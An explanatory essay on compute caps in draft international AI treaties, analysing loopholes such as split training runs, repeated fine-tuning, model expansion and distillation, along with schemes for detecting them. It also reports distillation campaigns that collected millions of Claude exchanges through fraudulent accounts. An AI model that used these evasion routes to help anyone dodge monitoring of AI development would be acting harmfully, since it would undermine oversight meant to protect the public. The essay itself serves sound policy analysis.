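# Circumventing training-compute caps in draft AI treaties, and the clauses meant to prevent it

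## Compute caps in draft treaties and the assumptions behind them

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI have published several draft treaties and policy plans built around such a cap, but no treaty of this kind is in force. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the United States and the European Union have so far used compute thresholds to trigger extra duties for developers, namely reporting, capability tests and incident monitoring. The drafts would instead ban anyone from crossing the threshold, which gives states and firms a much stronger reason to look for ways around it.

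### Counting operations

Current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a long list of numbers called parameters. To train a network, a computer feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, partly because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second.

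Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, gives the model its general command of language and facts. Post-training is any later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work, and it does not change the model's parameters.

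As a rule of thumb, the compute of a pre-training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

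The H100, an NVIDIA processor that several of the proposals use as a yardstick, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, one H100 would take about a century to do DeepSeek's calculation, and a thousand would take about 39 days. Real training runs take longer because chips run below their rated speed.

Inference takes far less compute than training. At two operations per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to write a thousand tokens, which is less than a tenth of a second of one H100's rated capacity. The drafters target training because of this gap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Inspectors therefore have far fewer places to watch if they monitor training.

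### The drafts and their limits

Two of the documents contain actual treaty articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the earlier set, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which Andrea Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. The Miotti–Wasil draft sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which states must prohibit AI systems, and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The prohibition covers "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" by civilians or armies.

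The other treaty text is longer and more detailed. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and a compute estimate in advance, and on-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Any set of linked chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept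 in a declared, monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms.

The remaining documents are policy proposals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), a book-length essay, recommends a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used for a model when the essay appeared. It would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) is a three-phase plan for policymakers whose first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Al Ramiah et al. describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, supply chains and licences that would let governments stop large training runs.

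*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a likely starting point for comparing these limits, sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals and lists the thresholds of the four that specify any. Two entries need careful reading. The "Miotti" column gives a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 treaty, because it refers to *A Narrow Path*, and the treaty is not among the eight proposals. The entry for the Pause Button paper lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, meaning a ban, but the paper gives that figure as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite, a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap co-wrote both works, so the stricter label may reflect what the group intended, but the sentence in the paper does not support it.

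| Proposal | Kind of text | Prohibited above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti–Wasil draft, in Miotti | Treaty articles | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Treaty articles with commentary | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
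| Aguirre proposal, by Aguirre | Policy essay | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting from 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Policy plan | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^19 FLOP/s; licensing from 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Policy white paper | – | 10^25 FLOP, as an example from other proposals | 10^20 FLOP/s, also an example |

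The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lower ones would restrict developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the cap in both treaty texts. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, when a training run of that size cost only about a million dollars, but no model of early 2025 would have exceeded a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and relies on liability law and licensing for systems below that level. The MIRI group would halt development well before it becomes dangerous, because nobody knows at what point that happens.

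### Why drafters count compute

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained, and afterwards it may be too late to act. A trained model is a file, which takes up about a terabyte for the largest openly available models, as Barnett notes. Ordinary training leaves many copies of this file on many machines, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. By contrast, a developer can calculate training compute from its plan before training starts, and an inspector can check the plan against the number of chips and the days they run.

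Scaling laws describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as pre-training compute rises, and companies use them to forecast the results of a large training run from small ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives two reasons why these laws are of little help to a treaty. First, nobody has found a reliable way to infer from a model's error rate on text whether it could carry out AI research or help with a biological weapon. Second, the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are currently changing.

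Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that testing a model during or after training finds only the dangers that testers thought of. They would still use broad capability tests to adjust the compute figure over time.

Another advantage of compute is that it depends on physical hardware. Software can be sent across borders at no cost, but a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to make advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Numerical limits also have a precedent in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a number like this avoids disputes over what words such as "large" mean.

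These points support measuring compute much more strongly than they support banning training runs above a compute cap. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as Aguirre concedes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different purposes call for different thresholds based on different metrics, of which compute is one. A misplaced filter causes some needless paperwork or misses a model that should have been examined, whereas a misplaced ban forbids harmless models or permits the dangerous ones it was meant to stop.

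The drafters argue that the second of those errors might be irreversible, so the cap should be low. That is reasonable if one shares their view of the stakes, but it does not establish how low the cap should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls its own choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

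### Breaking a cap and getting round it

If the MIRI draft were in force, a state that trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would violate it, whether it trained the model openly or in a secret data centre. The only open questions would be whether anyone detected the violation and how they responded.

Suppose a state takes a model that existed before the treaty and trains it further in five sessions, each of 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the post-training cap. If each session counts as a separate run, none exceeds the cap, and the state circumvents the treaty by following its wording while defeating its purpose. Inspectors would still know about the sessions, since each is above the monitored threshold, and could refuse to approve them. To avoid monitoring as well, the state would have to split the same training into about forty sessions.

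A treaty needs inspectors, intelligence and sanctions to deal with violations. Preventing circumvention requires better definitions, because even the most thorough inspector will find no breach if the activity complies with the treaty's wording.

Koopmanschap and Barten study treaty violations, and their results show problems that better definitions cannot fix. They divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored facilities do nothing forbidden, ensuring that new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a violation comes to need less compute, since in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to a known facility and governments can halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Without deliberate concealment, sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly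 detectable, chiefly by satellite, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. The figure rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of detection, could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours at rated speed, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. It would therefore be sufficient to break the 10^24 cap in the treaty texts but nearly useless for breaking Aguirre's cap of 10^27. A low cap leaves more margin for error about what is dangerous, but is harder to police. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that larger runs are easier to notice and says it gave this little weight.

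### What has to be true for a cap to work

Even if everybody obeyed a cap, it would achieve its purpose only under certain conditions. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, examines a regime modelled on the MIRI draft and names two: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and models that developers can train under the cap must not be dangerous. The regime's design implies a third condition, that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, because it lets people keep running them on that ground.

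Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, which makes the conditions stricter than they sound. The definition includes any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

Compute caps assume that dangerous training needs large, monitored clusters. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they are too slow to matter. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap. But developers can spread training over many sites that are each too small to trigger monitoring and together do the work of a large cluster. Training across borders can leave even a large, visible cluster unmonitored if no state accepts responsibility for it. Chips that fall outside the treaty's definition of hardware do not count towards a cluster. Better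 algorithms weaken the assumption more slowly, by reducing the size of the cluster that a dangerous model requires.

One assumption is that running existing models is safe. Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But their draft permits running any model that exists when the agreement takes effect, which they imagined would be one or two years later, so it would also permit stronger models developed in the meantime. The Miotti–Wasil draft avoids this problem for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by forbidding their possession and use. However, the weights of many such models are already public, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them.

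Inference-time scaling, which means letting a model work longer on each problem, is the obvious challenge to this assumption because it improves results without further training. Repeated fine-tuning of old models is another, since a model that was safe to run when the treaty was signed may not be safe after several rounds of additional training. The worst case for the regime is an existing model that can do AI research by itself, because it could find more efficient algorithms through inference alone and so weaken the other two assumptions as well.

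**Compute caps assume that models trained under the cap are not dangerous.** Most ways of circumventing a cap undermine this assumption, some by getting more capability out of each operation that the treaty counts. Better algorithms are the main example. In the studies that Barnett cites, estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Number formats are another example, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and a treaty has to decide how many operations on short numbers equal one on long numbers.

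The other routes use compute that the treaty does not count. Run splitting and repeated fine-tuning restart the count for each piece of work. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, leaves the larger model's training compute out of the count. How much compute these routes can leave uncounted depends on what each text limits. The MIRI draft limits a training run. The Miotti–Wasil draft limits a system, according to the compute "required to develop" it. Aguirre would limit all the compute that went into a model's output, including compute used to train earlier models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore allow quite different amounts of total compute for a finished model, depending on which of the three the parties signed.

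## Split runs, repeated fine-tuning and the definition of a training run

The MIRI draft caps each training run, so the amount of training it permits depends on where one run ends and the next begins. Training has no natural boundary between runs, because a developer can stop after any parameter update, save the parameters to a file and resume a week later in another building. Developers already save parameters routinely because chips fail during long runs. Splitting a run therefore has almost no effect on the model's quality, and only a definition of a training run can stop developers from restarting the compute count this way.

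### What counts as one run

Article II, paragraph 5 of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches over training settings and repeated self-play. Paragraph 7 defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". It also counts "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues set the lower post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP so that people could keep using old models but not change them much.

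The owner of a pre-agreement model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek-R1 took, could train it ten more times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, starting each run from the result of the previous one. Each run would be a tenth below the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. Together they would use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the cap and more than a fifth of the compute used in the original training.

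None of the draft's fifteen articles has a rule for adding runs together. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definitions of a training run and of post-training. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats the three thresholds and has no such rule either. A state that wanted to add up the ten runs would have to interpret "any computational process" as covering all of them together.

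It would have some good arguments. A process can have breaks, and if every break started a new run, a developer could reset the count by switching off the machines overnight. A search over training settings consists of many separate trainings, yet paragraph 5 treats the whole search as one run. The drafters' commentary also describes the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", and gives the purpose of the post-training cap as preventing "large modifications" to old models. Ten runs in a row can modify a model as much as one large run.

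The arguments for counting each run separately are closer to the text. Paragraph 5 lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as separate examples, although developers usually apply one after the other to the same model. Article IV requires a developer to report a run before it starts, with an estimate of its total FLOP, which makes sense only if the run has a planned end. Article V bars states from breaking up chip clusters, or rotating chips among sites, to escape monitoring, so the drafters could have written a similar ban on splitting runs into Article IV, but they did not. And if "total operations" meant all the computation that went into the model, the original 4 × 10^24 FLOP would count too. All further training of the model would then be illegal, and the 10^23 cap would serve no purpose.

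On balance the wording favours counting each run separately. The cumulative reading is most persuasive when one developer planned all ten runs in advance, with the same data and the same goal. It is much weaker if ten unrelated companies in turn download a published model, fine-tune it for their own purposes and publish the result, because the tenth company would then break the treaty on account of what the other nine had done.

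The draft protects better against split runs when the model is new. Paragraph 6 describes pre-training as "the training run by which an AI's parameters are initially optimized", before any adaptation to particular tasks. A developer that trains a new model on general text in five instalments is arguably still doing a single pre-training run. The same argument doesn't work for an existing model, because even general training of it counts as post-training from the first step.

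### Runs that inspectors see and runs they do not

In the example, inspectors could make up for the missing rule. Each run uses nine times the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it. Either can refuse, and the draft does not restrict their reasons. They would see from the training code they receive that the fourth run starts from the output of the third. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, can also test the finished model and pause "a training run or class of training runs". Attentive inspectors could therefore stop the owner at the second run. But they would be using their discretion, and a government that had approved three such runs would find it awkward to refuse the fourth for a reason that is not in the treaty.

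This safeguard does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, which Article IV, paragraph 3 allows "without oversight or approval". A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP add up to the same 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the owner need not report any of them.

The remaining limit is the speed of the hardware. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, would reach the post-training cap in 73 days and finish all hundred runs in about 22 months. In a monitored data centre, 1,000 H100s would finish them in eleven days. Inspectors there could watch every run but would have no grounds to object under Article IV.

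### Adding the runs together

The Aguirre proposal avoids the problem by adding fine-tuning to the compute of the base model. The total in the example is then 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, whether the owner uses ten runs or a hundred. The example would still be legal, because Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is about two hundred times higher. Negotiators could not simply combine this way of counting with MIRI's cap, because the base model is four times that cap before any fine-tuning. They would have to start the count on the day the agreement enters into force and require a report as soon as the sum passes 10^22.

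*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares precedents in existing and proposed laws. The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and an explanatory recital includes fine-tuning in the count. US Executive Order 14110, which has since lapsed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP but left open whether fine-tuning counted towards it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have fine-tuned a model from just below that threshold to well above it without triggering the bill.

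Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless advise against counting all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and many people do it. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, which is more than any regulator could follow. They propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the base model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The phrase "or in the aggregate" covers fine-tuning split across several runs, and the MIRI draft has no equivalent.

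| Way of counting | Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP | A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, each run separately | Legal if inspectors approve each run | Legal, with no report |
| MIRI draft, if post-training runs were added up | Illegal from the second run | Illegal from the twelfth run |
| Aguirre proposal | Counted in full, but far below the cap | Counted in full, but far below the cap |
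| 15% rule | Counted from the seventh run | Counted from the 67th run |

The 15% rule would be a poor fit for a ban. For this model, it leaves 6 × 10^23 FLOP uncounted, which is six times MIRI's post-training cap. The allowance also grows with the base model's training compute, so the most capable models get the most uncounted training. Pistillo and Villalobos designed the rule for reporting duties, where the worst outcome is that a regulator learns of a model late.

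Any cumulative rule also needs a record of which model descends from which. A company that trained its own base model has that record, but someone who downloads a much-modified model may not know how much training went into it and may not be able to find out.

### How much a small run adds

This matters only if small runs make a model noticeably more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15% from a scaling law in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, a study of language models. In their version of the formula, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so they take a 2% fall as the smallest one a tester could be confident about. Cutting error by 2% requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, and they round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

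The calculation shows when extra general training noticeably changes a model's average error on text. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses data for a specific purpose, and the paper's evidence suggests that much less than 15% of the original compute can be enough for a noticeable improvement. The paper compares three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Bloomz and Flan were trained to follow instructions, and Google trained Minerva on mathematics. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in every case and could improve test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention UL2R, a method that changes the exercises a model trains on, which reportedly brought drastic improvements for 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. For the model in the example, that is between 4 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The owner could do this in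 a single run and, at the lower end, would not have to report it to anyone.

Pistillo and Villalobos reply that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They may be right about how it works, but I do not think a treaty can rely on the distinction between existing and new abilities, because a dangerous ability that nobody could use before the fine-tuning is, for practical purposes, new.

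R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is a more recent case. DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning, and it was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1. These figures are rounded, so the further training could have taken anything from about 2 × 10^23 to a little over 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would prohibit that much training in a single run on an old model, but the ten runs in the earlier example provide a similar amount. The drafters warn that a method that made much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement and might arrive with little notice.

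### Enlarged networks and assembled parts

A developer can also use model expansion, which means building the parameters of a small trained model into a larger one and then training the larger model. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect studies in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute of training from scratch. In one experiment, researchers spent 1% of the total compute on the small model and then matched an ordinary run with about half the operations. Most of these tests used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the 76% figure comes from an image model, so the savings at the scale of treaty caps are uncertain.

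The MIRI draft does not settle whether an enlarged pre-agreement model counts as the old model or a new one. If it is the old model, the 10^23 FLOP cap applies. If it is a new one, its owner may use up to 10^24 FLOP, which at the reported savings would match training from scratch with 1.25 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs above the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body, which could leave expansion off the list. The whitelist does not apply to smaller runs.

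Cumulative counting catches a developer who keeps the original training and the enlargement under the cap separately, but it doesn't account for the operations saved by enlarging a model rather than training one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for a cautious regulator. The same ratios would lower MIRI's 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23. But someone would have to keep the discount up to date as the technique improves.

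Developers may also be able to train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards. Many large models contain "experts", which are sections of the network, and only a few of them process any given token. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained experts independently and combined them with some final fine-tuning. Nobody had shown that this works for the largest models, whose developers train all the experts together.

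If joining separately trained copies of a model does work, a cumulative clause can miss most of the training. Suppose the owner of the old model makes ten copies, trains each with 9 × 10^22 FLOP in parallel, joins them, and finishes with a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP. A clause that follows a single line of descent would count 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the post-training cap, although more than nine times as much went into the assembled model. The clause has to add up the training of every copy and count the shared base only once.

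### Detecting split workloads

Seferis and Fist ask whether cloud providers could detect a split run. They call splitting a run "structuring", a banking term for breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Their scheme assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. The providers would use the number of operations, the operations per second and the traffic between machines, most of which they already measure. They would not need to read a customer's code or data.

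The provider first labels a job as training if it exceeds set levels on all three measures or the customer declares it as training, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the level for a single job at 10^24, so that the pieces of a split run are still detected. The provider then adds up each customer's labelled jobs that follow one another, as well as those that run side by side and exchange a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold, or a combined speed above the set level, leads to an inspection.

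The speed test is useful because a customer who divides a run into many jobs must still finish them all before the model is out of date. Seferis and Fist assume that developers will not wait longer than about 18 months, and count the scheme as a success if evading it takes three years or more. Disguising a job with fake activity does not help much either, because the customer cannot remove the operations that training needs.

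Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and did not test the scheme on real workloads. They concede that it fails if parts of a model can train almost independently, because no traffic would then connect them. The scheme also adds up jobs by customer, so a chain of separate companies that pass a model along would escape it unless someone recognised them as one group. It does not cover developers that own their data centres.

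A low cap makes detection much harder. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years takes about 1,100 H100s at rated speed, which would be hard for a cloud provider to overlook. Reaching MIRI's cap of 10^24 over the same period takes about eleven H100s, and reaching its post-training cap takes about one. Providers would then have to watch customers who rent a single chip, and many people would not need a cloud provider. Even perfect detection would not help under the present MIRI text, because it has no rule that makes the combined total of several runs illegal.

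### Capping a developer's research

Another option is to stop counting runs and limit how much of its computing power a developer may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed this in November for AI companies. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the share used for each purpose. An independent auditor would check the figures. The company would then hold capabilities research and development to a fixed share of its computing power, such as 15%. Safety research and service to customers could grow.

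Developers gain nothing by splitting a run under such a cap, because ten fine-tunes, an enlarged network and ten separately trained experts all draw on the same allowance. So do the experiments that precede a large run, which training caps do not count. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research, so a 15% cap would cut the capabilities work by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year.

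The drawbacks are considerable too. Useful products would arrive later along with dangerous ones. Auditors would need access to records of which models and data a company works with, which are among its most valuable secrets. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, so some safety research would have to compete for the 15%. Disputes over what counts as one run would be replaced by disputes over what counts as capabilities research, for which Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition.

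The compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows with the company. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could devote 150,000 of them to capabilities, enough to perform 10^24 operations in under two hours at rated speed. It could raise its allowance further by buying more chips and using most of them to serve customers. Larsen and Dean do not expect the cap to be enough alone, and would use the year it provides to put a more durable regime in place. MIRI's agreement is one candidate.

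## Distillation and the compute a model inherits from its teacher

Distillation passes an existing model's abilities to a different model, while fine-tuning changes the existing model itself. A developer runs a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on its outputs. The student's compute count starts at zero. The teacher's parameters don't change, so running it is inference, which a cap on training runs doesn't cover. The computation that made the teacher capable belongs to an earlier run, perhaps by another company in another country.

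### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%. In ordinary training, a student learns only that the right answer was Canberra. In the oldest form of distillation, it learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Its error on each token is −Σ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student learns more from each sentence this way, including that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not. The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which usually means owning the teacher or having a copy of its parameters.

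A cruder method needs only the teacher's written answers. A customer of a commercial model can ask it many questions, save the replies, and train a student model to predict them as if a person had written them. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned this way from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A student can also train on the reasoning that models such as R1 write out before they answer, so it learns from every step of a solution and not just the last line. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check the final answers automatically and discard the reasoning that led to wrong ones. The remaining examples can be more reliable than the teacher's unfiltered output.

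### How much a student gains

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its January 2025 paper on R1, using copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Another copy trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, without any reinforcement learning, and solved 72.6%. On a set of programming problems, the first copy scored 40.2% and the second 57.2%.

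Training the student took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student went through them twice. Under the MIRI draft, that would be a post-training run at less than a third of the monitored threshold, and nobody would have to report it. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over a thousand times as much, which is not counted in the comparison with reinforcement learning.

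Also in early 2025, a Stanford-led team trained a model called s1 at a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned a version of the same Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's AIME score rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a cluster just small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI draft, and used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

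Alibaba's May 2025 report on its Qwen3 models compares reinforcement learning with distillation, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Distillation, in which a larger Qwen3 model corrected the student's own attempts token by token, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. If the processors were H100s running at half their rated speed, reinforcement learning took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need the inspectors' approval, and distillation took about 3 × 10^21, which would not.

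All these students learned from existing teachers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by researchers at Apple, also considers developers who must train the teacher themselves. It covers models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With an existing teacher, or one shared among many students, distillation beat ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. A developer who needed a new teacher for a single student usually did better to use all the compute on ordinary training. Much of the saving from distillation therefore comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A treaty that leaves existing models in use provides plenty of teachers that have already been trained.

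Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They base this partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, but a model a tenth of the size does not necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train. In the one comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Their evidence also predates 2025, and the reasoning experiments suggest much larger savings on narrow tasks.

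A student may be too small to reproduce what its teacher does, and the Apple researchers found that beyond some point a stronger teacher made a student worse. A student also learns mainly what its examples cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Berkeley researchers found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident style but improved little on tasks that were rare in their training data.

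The teacher's ability limits the student less strictly. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a game-playing student with several specialist teachers needed about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch, and it eventually beat that model's final score by 42%. The student also practised the games itself, so it could keep improving when it had nothing left to copy from its teachers.

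### Reports of distillation by rivals

Companies also distil their competitors' models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

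These are large numbers of exchanges for a customer, but training on them would take too little compute to exceed the treaty's caps. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 could train on all 16 million exchanges with about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below MIRI's monitored threshold. Training on Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still below the post-training cap.

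In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms that they say took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and they call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's strongest models do seem to have been harder to reach, since only one distillation case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

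Both accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with these firms, and the agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025, months before either teacher came out. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, but it is poor evidence of how much its model improved.

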